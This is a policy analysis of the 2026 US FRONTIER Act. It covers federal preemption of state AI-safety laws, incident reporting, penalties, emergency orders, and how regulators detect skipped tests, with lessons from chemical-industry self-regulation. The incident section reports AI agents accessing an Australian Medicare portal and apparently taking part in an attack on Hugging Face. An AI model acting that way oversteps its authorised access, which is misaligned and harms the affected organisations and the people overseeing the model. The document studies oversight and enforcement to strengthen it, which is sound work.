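Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July bill, narrowed the ban to three subjects: what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how they manage those risks, and reports of safety incidents. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on these subjects. The bill expressly preserves general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for children, and rules on what state governments buy. California's training-data law would probably survive because it isn't about catastrophic risk. But section 9 has no expiry date, so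 the narrower ban would also be permanent.

States would still help enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general could opt in to receive assessment reports on very large developers and sue one that broke the assessment rules. If the U.S. Attorney General sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait.

On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a further revision and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The summary calls for floor preemption, which would override only weaker state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains.

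### One strict state law under each version

Suppose a state passes a law with five clauses after the national law has taken effect:

1. A large developer must publish the full results of its biological-weapons tests before it releases a model.
2. An auditor chosen by the state must examine the developer every three months.
3. The developer must tell the state within 24 hours about any incident in which a model injures someone.
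4. Nobody outside the company's testing team may use a new model until it has passed the biological tests.
5. A company that offers a chatbot to children must publish a child-safety plan.

| Clause | June draft | July bill | November summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test results | Probably falls | Falls | Stands |
| 2. State auditor | Falls for work before release; may stand afterwards | Falls | Stands |
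| 3. Incident reports | Falls for incidents before release; stands afterwards | Falls | Unclear |
| 4. No internal use before testing | Probably falls | Probably stands | Stands |
| 5. Child-safety plan | Stands | Stands | Stands |

Under the June draft, whether the state can demand a report depends mostly on when the injury happens. The state can't demand one if the model injures somebody in May, while only the company's engineers are using it, but it can if the model injures a customer in October, a month after release. The state might argue that internal use already counts as deployment, because the definition of "deploy" in this part of the draft doesn't mention outside customers. If a court agreed, clause 4 and much of clause 3 would survive.

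Clause 4 isn't a duty to disclose, report or submit to an outside audit, so it falls outside the July bill's three subjects. Oddly, the state could therefore forbid engineers to use an untested model but couldn't make the company publish the test results. A developer would surely challenge clause 4 anyway. The bill's exception for state rules on use covers only rules that impose no duties on developers' training, testing or release, and the developer would argue that Congress therefore meant to keep states out of those matters altogether.

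Section 9 of the bill would have a similar effect on a real proposal, Doug Fiefia's Utah bill, HB 286. HB 286 would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents, and section 9 would bar both duties. Its requirement for a child-protection plan for popular chatbots would survive. Its right for whistleblowers to sue would probably survive too, because employee protection isn't one of the three subjects.

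The July bill doesn't define a "new" obligation, so its effect on existing state laws is unclear. If "new" means "adopted after this Act", California could keep its law for good but Utah could never copy it. If it means "additional to this Act", California could enforce the parts of its law that match federal law but not the stricter parts. The July summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, which favours the second reading. Courts usually give more weight to a statute's text than to a sponsor's summary, so Congress should replace the word if it wants a predictable result.

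### Where states would lose power and nothing would replace it

Section 9 restricts state rules for anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, while federal duties begin only at 10^26 operations. A company that trained a dangerous model with 2 × 10^25 operations would not need a safety framework under federal law, and no state could require it to publish one.

This gap would widen as training became more efficient, because the Under Secretary couldn't lower the federal threshold and states couldn't regulate the three subjects. Congress could avoid the problem by protecting a developer from a state rule only when that developer owes a matching federal duty.

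The definition of "developer" could also cause disputes well outside frontier AI. Suppose a hospital trains its own small model to summarise patients' notes, and the state requires hospitals to report dangerous errors by such models. The hospital could claim to be a developer reporting a "safety incident", one of the three subjects. The state would reply that it is regulating the model's use, which the bill allows. The state has the better argument, but it might have to win a lawsuit to keep its rule.

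There is also a gap in time, because Section 9 would apparently apply as soon as the bill became law, while large developers would have at least a year to publish their federal frameworks. On the stricter reading of "new", California might have to stop enforcing parts of its requirement a year before anything replaced them. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise welcomed the bill, asked Congress not to displace state laws until their federal replacements are ready, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. Waiting would burden industry very little, since companies already comply with those state laws.

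### The case for a single rule

The strongest argument against letting states demand more is that rules that seem reasonable individually can be burdensome together. Suppose five states each require their own version of a biological test, and each test takes three weeks and costs $2 million. The tests would cost $10 million in total and, if run one after another, delay the model by 15 weeks. A large developer could easily afford the cost, but the delay would matter a great deal, and the tests would occupy specialists who could be looking for other dangers.

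At the December panel, Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, warned that inconsistent requirements burden small businesses most and could lead some services to leave a state, Keith reports. His examples included laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. A company can't satisfy rules like these by following the strictest one, as it could if one state required a report within 15 days and another within 72 hours.

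CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, of which about $561 billion would come from extra tax revenue due to faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If the government collects 17 cents in tax on each extra dollar of output, $561 billion in revenue implies about $3.3 trillion in extra output.

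Safety reports from a handful of frontier developers seem very unlikely to hold back nearly that much. Wagener's figure is for state AI laws in general, and he produced it eight months before the FRONTIER Act. It therefore provides very little evidence about whether Congress should block stricter state rules on three narrow subjects.

A better economic argument for a ceiling doesn't depend on the estimate. Suppose a state rule would cost developers and their customers $1 billion nationwide and prevent only $400 million in expected harm. A state with 5 percent of the population would gain $20 million if the harm were spread evenly. If few developers or investors lived there, it might bear only 1 percent of the cost, or $10 million. Its legislature would pass the rule even though the country would lose $600 million. This is the reverse of free-riding, since the state gets the protection while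 people elsewhere bear most of the cost.

A state could adopt an excessively strict rule, but Congress could then override it. A ceiling set in advance would also block good state rules, including those that would correct a mistake in the national standard. Existing state laws on frontier developers mostly require what companies already do, so the danger of excessive strictness is largely hypothetical so far.

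OpenAI has favoured another route to uniformity, in which states pass matching laws that together form a de facto national standard. States can do this without Congress. New York, for example, adopted California's coverage tests. A company would then have one main set of rules, which states could still change if the rules proved too weak.

Matching state laws last only as long as legislatures support them. Democrats flipped six governorships in November and took full control of six more states, and Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress. A newly elected majority may want to go further than California, or may copy California's modest law along with its flaws. Matching laws also don't create a national office that can update what frameworks must contain. They would therefore be a useful stopgap but wouldn't replace a national floor.

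### The case for keeping state powers

State legislators mainly object to losing their ability to respond to dangers that Congress has not foreseen. On 16 June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the June draft. They predicted that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", Broadband Breakfast reports. The draft's distinction between development and deployment gives that prediction some support. A rule against selling untested models governs sales, but a company could sue, claiming that it regulates testing.

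Fiefia, who signed the letter, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". That complaint fits the June draft but not the July ban, which has no expiry date. He also argued that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. The FRONTIER Act is evidence for this argument, since much of it resembles duties that California and New York adopted first.

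States aren't always quick, however. New York's RAISE Act will take effect about 18 months after the legislature first passed it, which is half the length of the freeze Fiefia opposes. He would also have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, so his position leaves room for a national rule on frontier developers. He could consistently accept a limited ban on state laws about those risks if the national standard was strong and officials could update it. Until Congress passes such a standard, he has good reason to bring back his Utah bill, as he plans to do.

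The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, wants Congress to build on the strongest state protections. At the panel, its president, Alan Butler, proposed that Congress match those protections in federal law and leave any direct conflicts between state and federal law to ordinary *conflict preemption*. Under that doctrine, federal law overrides a state law if a company can't obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do.

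Butler's position is closer to Schruers's than it first appears. Schruers said that he wants a harmonised national approach and that preemption "for its own sake" isn't the objective. If the national rule were as strong as the strictest state law, few states would have a reason to add to it, and companies would in practice face one standard. The two disagree about what should happen if the national rule is weaker. Butler would let states add stricter requirements, so companies would still face several standards.

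One objection to Butler's proposal is that the strictest rule on each subject may come from a different state. Illinois requires audits, New York has a short deadline for reports, and California requires summaries of the risks from internal use. A federal law that combined all three would be stricter than any one state's law. This would change little for companies that operate in all three states, since they will have to meet every requirement anyway. It would matter more if the strictest rules came from states that some developers could avoid.

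EPIC has also opposed attempts to override state law without Congress. Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 directed the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. Butler replied that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC answered that the commission has no such power either.

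Pressure of this kind may work even if EPIC is right about the law. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker, notice-based law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. It isn't clear how much the lawsuits contributed, since the state may have had its own reasons to weaken the law. EPIC's legal objection doesn't apply to a federal statute like the FRONTIER Act, because Congress has the power to displace state law. The argument over that act is about whether Congress should use this power.

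### Narrowing the ban

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI would rather narrow a bill's preemption than reject the bill over it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it "net-negative as written". Within a week of the FRONTIER Act's introduction, he called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still wanted some flaws fixed.

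His argument is attractive because a national law, unlike separate state laws, can give one office the power to set minimum requirements for every framework and license assessors for the whole country. Giving up some overlapping state duties might be a reasonable trade for that. The trade is harder to judge when the federal benefits depend on an office that doesn't exist yet, while the states would lose their powers immediately and permanently. Applying the June draft's three-year limit to the July bill's narrower ban would force Congress to check whether the trade had worked.

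A floor would restrict the states even less, but it may also be harder to pass. Industry groups have less reason to support new federal duties if stricter state laws remain in force, and Obernolte hasn't signed on to Trahan's revision. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Even if every Democrat supported a floor, they would need four Republican votes and a president willing to sign it. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

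Not all Republicans want a ceiling, however. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called federal preemption a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Roy's statement and the Senate vote suggest that a broad freeze has little chance of passing, but they don't show that a floor would get enough votes.

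If the only alternative to the July clause is no federal law, Bullock's approach seems sensible, provided Congress first closes the gaps in coverage and timing. Otherwise, the bill could leave some developers under weaker rules than they face now. If Congress can pass a minimum that states may exceed, it can create the national office and still let states correct its mistakes.

### Who decides what is "more protective"?

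A floor requires somebody to compare state law with federal law, and published accounts of Trahan's summary don't identify who would do it. Clause 3 of the invented state law shows why the comparison is difficult. It requires a report within 24 hours, rather than the FRONTIER Act's usual 72, but only if a model has injured someone. If a developer has ten serious incidents a year and two of them injure people, the state gets two quick reports and the federal government gets ten slower ones. The state rule is better for responding to an emergency, but it makes patterns harder to spot because the state doesn't receive reports of the other eight incidents.

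Comparing whole laws would be even less predictable. A state law could combine excellent audits with a poor definition of catastrophic risk, and if a judge decided that the law was weaker overall, the audit requirements would be struck down too. Congress should therefore require courts to compare each provision separately.

A state rule might demand more from companies without protecting anyone. For example, a state could require developers to publish every request that has ever got past a model's safeguards. This would help outside researchers but also give attackers a list of methods to try, so the amount a company had to publish wouldn't show whether the public was safer.

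The Under Secretary could make the comparison, much as OSHA judges whether state safety plans are at least as effective as its own. That would draw on technical expertise and produce one answer for the whole country. But it would let an administration that dislikes state regulation block stricter laws by calling them less protective. The White House has already told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, so states would have reason to distrust the process.

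Courts are more independent, but they are slow and know less about AI. If a state rule stayed in force during a lawsuit and turned out to be weaker, the company would have filed some unnecessary reports. If a judge suspended a rule that turned out to be stronger, people would lose its protection until the case ended, which could take years. The law should therefore keep a state rule in force until the company proves that it is weaker.

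Congress could avoid most of these comparisons by keeping federal duties in force everywhere and letting states add to them, except where a developer can't comply with both. If a company must still obey federal law, a weaker state rule doesn't reduce anyone's safety. At worst, it creates duplicate paperwork, which officials could reduce by accepting one form for both governments. Under clause 3, the developer would report the two injuries to the state within 24 hours and all ten incidents to the federal government within 72 hours, and no judge would have to decide which rule was more protective.

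## Detecting and penalising what happens before release

The federal government would receive those ten incident reports only if the developer noticed the incidents and chose to send them. Four things are especially hard for a regulator to see:

- A training run. A company can start one in its own data centre without telling anybody.
- A skipped test. It leaves no result to examine, so a file with nine test reports looks complete to somebody who doesn't know there should be ten.
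- Internal use of an unreleased model. The company's own logs may be the only record.
- An incident that nobody reports. If a model damages only its developer's computers, no outsider has a reason to complain.

### How large a penalty has to be

A developer that cares only about its own payoff will obey a rule if

probability of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

In the game between five developers, a developer gained 12.5 by cheating on a floor of 6. If officials detect one cheat in four, the penalty must therefore be at least 50.

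A larger fine can make up for poor detection only up to a point. The cheat in the game earns 54.5, just enough to pay a fine of 50. If officials detected one cheat in five, the fine would have to be 62.5, which is more than the cheat has. If a fine can take no more than the cheat's earnings, it deters only when the chance of detection is at least 23 percent. Below that, officials have to find more violations or threaten something other than a fine, such as stopping work on the model.

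False accusations also weaken deterrence. Suppose officials catch a quarter of cheats but wrongly punish one honest developer in 20. Honesty then lowers the chance of a penalty by only 20 percentage points, so the penalty must rise from 50 to 62.5 to deter cheating as well as before. Honest developers would pay an average of about 3 each for things they hadn't done. This is a concern for AI because safety tests are noisy enough that two competent assessors could reach different results on the same model.

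### Inspected and uninspected work

Stricter inspection of one task can also lead a company to neglect another. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. If the duties compete for the worker's time and energy, paying more for the measured ones draws effort away from the rest. A teacher whose salary depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time on anything the test leaves out.

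A developer's safety work can be divided in the same way. Let a be the work that inspectors check, such as tests before release, and let b be the work that they don't check, such as monitoring how engineers use a model internally. As in the five-developer game, each unit of effort is worth 1 to the developer after allowing for lost speed. If the cost depends on total effort, the developer's net benefit from its own work is

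(a + b) − (a + b)²/2

With no rule, the developer does 1 unit of safety work in total, which it might split equally between inspected and uninspected work. If the law requires 6 units of inspected work, then once the developer has done them, another unit of either kind would cost it about 6 and bring a benefit of only 1. It therefore does no uninspected work.

Total effort has still risen from 1 to 6, which is a large improvement if the two kinds of work can replace each other. But if a system is only as safe as its weakest part, the rule has made things worse. A thief will steal the model from the unguarded internal server, however well the company tested the public version.

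The result depends on how much the two tasks compete for the same resources. If each has its own staff and budget, with costs of a²/2 and b²/2, the developer does one unit of uninspected work with or without the rule. Partial competition adds a cost of d × a × b, where d measures how strongly the tasks compete. Uninspected work is then 1 − 6d, so a fairly small overlap, with d at one sixth, is enough to eliminate it.

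For AI companies, the overlap is probably large in the short run, because few people can do this work, and smaller over several years as companies train more people. Doing one task can also make the other easier, which makes d negative. For example, a logging system that a company builds for its inspectors might make internal monitoring cheaper.

Giving inspected and uninspected work to different teams with separate budgets would reduce the problem. Inspectors could also stop announcing what they will check. Suppose the law requires 3 units of each kind of work, which costs the developer the same as 6 units of one kind, and inspectors check one of the two at random. Dropping one kind entirely gains the developer 10.5, and inspectors catch it half the time, so a penalty of 21 is enough to deter it. Cutting both gains 12.5, but inspectors always catch it, so the same penalty deters that too.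 This assumes that inspectors can check both kinds of work.

### Registration and computing records

Registration shows which companies develop AI and whom to contact at each. But the registration form in the July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives wouldn't cover models, training runs or computing power. A large developer that failed to register would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is little for a company that spends hundreds of millions a year on AI.

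Officials would learn more from reports on computing power, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't require. Suppose a company reports having 50,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 58 days, or at most six such runs a year. If the company declares three, officials can calculate the remaining capacity and ask how the company used it.

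A company asked what its chips were doing will often answer that they were serving customers, and a figure for total computing power can't show whether that is true. Records of how the company divided its chips between jobs would help, as would separate reports from the owners of any data centres it rents. Neither would reveal a dangerous model trained with less computing power than the threshold.

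Computing records also show little about how a company uses a finished model. In October, ARI proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Under the July bill's usual three-month schedule for summaries of internal risks, if a company began using a model on 2 January, officials might not hear about it until the end of March. The company also writes the summaries itself, so they mainly cover risks that it has found and is willing to describe.

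### Incident deadlines and the events of 2026

OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026. The company knew about it in August and reported it to the government in September.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only one of the two delays. Under the July bill, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the access counted as such an incident, OpenAI would have had to report it within days of learning of it. The deadline would not have shortened the delay between June and August, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the access. The report would also have gone to the US Commerce Department. The bill has no general duty to tell the victim, so Australian officials might have had to wait for the US government to tell them.

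The July attack on Hugging Face came to light much faster. It took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July, the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill. The matter was evidently public by then, since a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that day quoted a supporter who said an incident from that week was the kind that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

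In this case the deadline would have added little, because the victim had gone public before the developer knew about its own part in the attack. Outside victims can be good at detecting incidents, but not those that stay inside the company. Two cases are too few to estimate how often incidents go unnoticed or unreported, and both of these eventually became public.

A company that notices an incident may still prefer to hide it. Suppose reporting it would cost the company $30 million in delays and lost customers, and the bill's maximum fine for hiding it for 100 days is $100 million. Hiding the incident is then cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is at least 30 percent.

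Congress could make incidents safer to report instead of penalising silence. The ROOT CAUSE Act, one of several bills covered in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including AI-related ones. The board could recommend changes but not enforce them, and nobody would face liability based on its findings. Engineers might speak more freely to such a board than to a prosecutor. But the board would have to learn of an incident and then approve an investigation by majority vote.

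Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting. They also expect the new Democratic majorities to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Congressional committees can subpoena documents, so they could investigate the events of 2026 without waiting for a new law.

### Protection for employees who report violations

Employees can reveal all four things that regulators struggle to see. If 20 engineers know that their company skipped a test and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, there is a 33 percent chance that at least one will. If legal protection raises each engineer's chance to 5 percent, the combined chance rises to 64 percent. If the company gains 12.5 by cheating, the penalty needed to deter it then falls from about 38 to about 20.

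These figures are probably optimistic because colleagues influence one another. If a manager frightens one engineer into silence, the other 19 may keep quiet too. A company can also restrict knowledge of a violation to a few people. If only three engineers know, the chance that at least one reports it is 14 percent, even using the higher individual chance. Employees also have to recognise a breach before they can report it, which is hard when the safety framework is vague.

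The June draft would have prohibited AI companies from retaliating against employees who lawfully reported violations of federal AI law. California and Illinois go further, as FPF explains, by requiring frontier developers to tell relevant employees about their rights and give them a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The July bill has no section on whistleblowers. It would let any member of the public, including an employee, report a critical safety incident confidentially, but it would give employees no new protection against being fired. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore reports from the public.

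Restoring the June protection would be one of the cheapest improvements to the bill because it would need no new inspectors. A company that keeps its promises would have little to fear from it.

### Assessors and evaluators inside the company

The July bill requires companies to give licensed assessors "timely" access on request, though a company may argue about how quickly that is. The summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes the access as "at any time", which is broader than the bill's wording. An assessor's report must describe any material limits on its access to the company, which discourages the company from refusing requests.

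This kind of access is good at exposing false claims about work the company has recorded, but worse at exposing tests that never took place. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight under the bill begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The bill requires developers to keep assessment reports and supporting material for at least five years, but it doesn't expressly require them to log each test as they run it.

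Regulations could require a company to list its planned tests before training begins and record each result on the day of the test. The company could send the regulator a *cryptographic hash* of the log every week. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. An assessor could use the hashes months later to check that nobody had rewritten the log, without the regulator holding the company's secrets. A planned test with no recorded result would show that the company had skipped it. An employee could still enter a false result on the day, so somebody would have to repeat a sample of the tests.

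Government examiners could do some of this work. The NSA review in Gottheimer's bill would also require developers to hand over information about training and safety tests. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary version, in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Both reviews would come too late to detect risks from months of earlier internal use.

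Placing evaluators inside a company deals with that problem more directly. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit his company to admitting embedded third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works in the building can notice engineers using a model before its tests have finished, while an assessor who visits twice a year would have to find that in the logs.

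Embedded evaluators can still miss work done in another office or on a system they can't access. They may also become reluctant to embarrass people they work beside, so independence matters at least as much for them as for other assessors. These arrangements are also pledges, which a company can withdraw when an evaluator becomes inconvenient. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) states that the FRONTIER Act would embed evaluators in the laboratories, but the July text requires only ongoing assessment and access on request.

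Bogen argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". An evaluator who finds that a company skipped a test needs to be able to report it to someone with the power to act. A law could let embedded evaluators contact the regulator directly, and require a company that removes an evaluator to explain why within a few days.

None of these instruments has to catch everything. If employee reports, computing records and an assessor's checks each had an independent 10 percent chance of exposing a skipped test, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 27 percent, slightly better than the one-in-four chance in the earlier example. But the channels often won't be independent. A company that falsifies its logs, for example, would weaken several at once.

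### A million dollars a day

Most violations of the FRONTIER Act would carry a fine of up to $1 million, and each day a violation continued would count as another violation. A violation that lasted all year could therefore cost up to $365 million.

| Law or bill | Fine |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, most duties | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, registration | $10,000 a day |
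| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | Up to $10 million per violation per day |
| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Senate bill S. 2938 | At least $1 million a day |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

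A $365 million fine would be serious for a company that only just qualifies as very large. The revenue threshold for that tier works out at about $1.67 billion a year, so the fine would take 22 percent of the company's annual revenue.

The leading developers are now much bigger than that. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was approaching $70 billion, according to unnamed sources in Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). If these figures are roughly right, $365 million is between 0.5 and 0.6 percent of either company's annual revenue, or about two days' sales.

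Suppose a company with $65 billion in revenue expects a new model to raise its sales by 5 percent, and half of the extra sales are profit. Each day of earlier release is then worth about $4.5 million. If the company releases the model a week before it finishes a required test, it gains about $31 million and risks a $7 million fine. It still profits even if officials are certain to catch it. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the maximum fine would have to be about $18 million a day to deter the company.

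This leaves out the damage to the company's reputation and the Attorney General's power to seek a court order forcing it to comply. An order to withdraw a model until the company has tested it could cost far more than the fine. The reputational damage and the court order also depend on detection.

S. 2938, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would prohibit anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without complying with its evaluation programme, and sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and describes the fine as high enough to hurt even the largest companies. That is doubtful for the minimum fine, because a company with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every eight minutes, and the ban on deployment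 would hurt such a company much more.

State fines are hard to compare with federal ones. FPF thought the June draft's penalties, which had the same daily structure, might be less strict than the states', because state laws don't clearly cap the fine for a continuing violation at $1 million a day. But if a court treated a year-long breach in California as one violation, the state fine would be $1 million and the federal fine could be $365 million.

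A fine set as a percentage of revenue, as in Europe, would grow with the company's revenue. Three percent of $65 billion is $1.95 billion, more than five times the FRONTIER Act's yearly maximum for one continuing violation. Congress could instead set the fine at the company's gain from cheating divided by the estimated chance of detection. This follows the deterrence condition exactly, but officials would have to prove both numbers in court, so a percentage of revenue is probably more practical.

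### Emergency orders

Fines punish a company after a violation, when it may be too late to prevent harm. The FRONTIER Act would therefore let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover the whole model or only certain uses and users.

The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary judgment that the risk exists. The company must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that. If the Secretary served the order on 1 March, the process could run as follows:

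1. The company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing.
2. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, after 45 days, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order. A final order needs a written finding that the risk is imminent.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

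The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. Courts generally can't review a provisional order before the final order is issued, except on constitutional grounds. If the model earned $20 million a day, a mistaken order could cost the company $900 million before an ordinary legal challenge became possible. The hearing offers some protection, although the Secretary who issued the order also decides the outcome.

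Even so, the bill's approach is better than improvising. LawAI criticises an earlier federal intervention in which officials, apparently caught by surprise, used powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process. Under the bill, a company would at least know the grounds for an order and how to have it lifted.

An order also normally covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't escape the order by training a smaller copy. The bill's general definition of a frontier model leaves that loophole open.

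A fine of $10 million a day might not stop a company with daily revenue of $178 million from ignoring an order against its main product. The criminal penalties are more likely to, because an executive can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs somebody else to, could go to prison for up to ten years.

The main weakness is that the Secretary needs evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and a company that skipped the relevant test may not have produced any. The Attorney General could ask a court to order the test, but the model might remain in use during the case. Congress could let the Secretary briefly restrict a model whenever a required test is missing, without first showing that the model is dangerous. The company could end the restriction by running the test.

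## Evidence on free-riding from the chemical and nuclear industries

The race models predict that companies will spend too little on preventing accidents when the rest of the industry shares the harm from them. Nobody has tested this directly on frontier developers, but the American chemical and nuclear industries have faced the same problem. In each, a disaster at one company damaged the reputation of all the others, and the companies set up a programme to raise everyone's standards. The chemical programme doesn't seem to have made its members pollute less. The nuclear one probably made reactors safer, although this is harder to prove.

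### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The next year, Canadian chemical companies launched a safety programme called Responsible Care, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied other dangerous industries after the 2010 spill. The main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted the programme in 1989 and required its members to take part.

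According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), chemical companies acted together to protect their shared reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies, so accidents at careless companies also hurt careful ones.

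Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required continuing reductions but didn't specify how large, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment that nobody outside the company had to verify.

The association could expel a member that ignored the codes, but it never did. A board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits the penalties competitors can agree to impose on one another. Expulsion was also a weak threat because, as Nash points out, companies can get many of the benefits of a trade association, such as its lobbying, without joining.

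### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used federal reports of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business. The programme had only 130 to 160 member firms, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

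Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a respectable label or the most to learn from other members.

After 1990, members' relative emissions improved about 0.045 standard deviations a year more slowly than non-members'. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it provides little evidence. The results are stronger evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm.

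After the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully advertise large reductions that the programme hadn't caused.

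Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They wanted to separate the effect of joining the programme from other differences between firms that join and firms that don't. Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example of one of their methods. If Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join, and its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so any change there is probably due to membership.

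Membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 percent. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so the increase would cancel about three and a half years of progress. The method would fail if a company such as Dow used what it learned at its plants in New Jersey to clean up its plants in Louisiana as well, but that error would make the programme look better than it was.

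The same economists found a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69 percent reduction. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave an estimate of 0.66 per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain, but both estimates indicate that the programme reduced accidents.

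A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, a voluntary programme for AI might do more to prevent the theft of model weights, which hurts the developer, than to stop a model from helping a stranger build a weapon.

### Compulsory certification

In 2002, the association announced that outside auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. By 2002 the law already required 75 percent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, according to a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado. Members that only followed the old codes were therefore doing little more than the law required.

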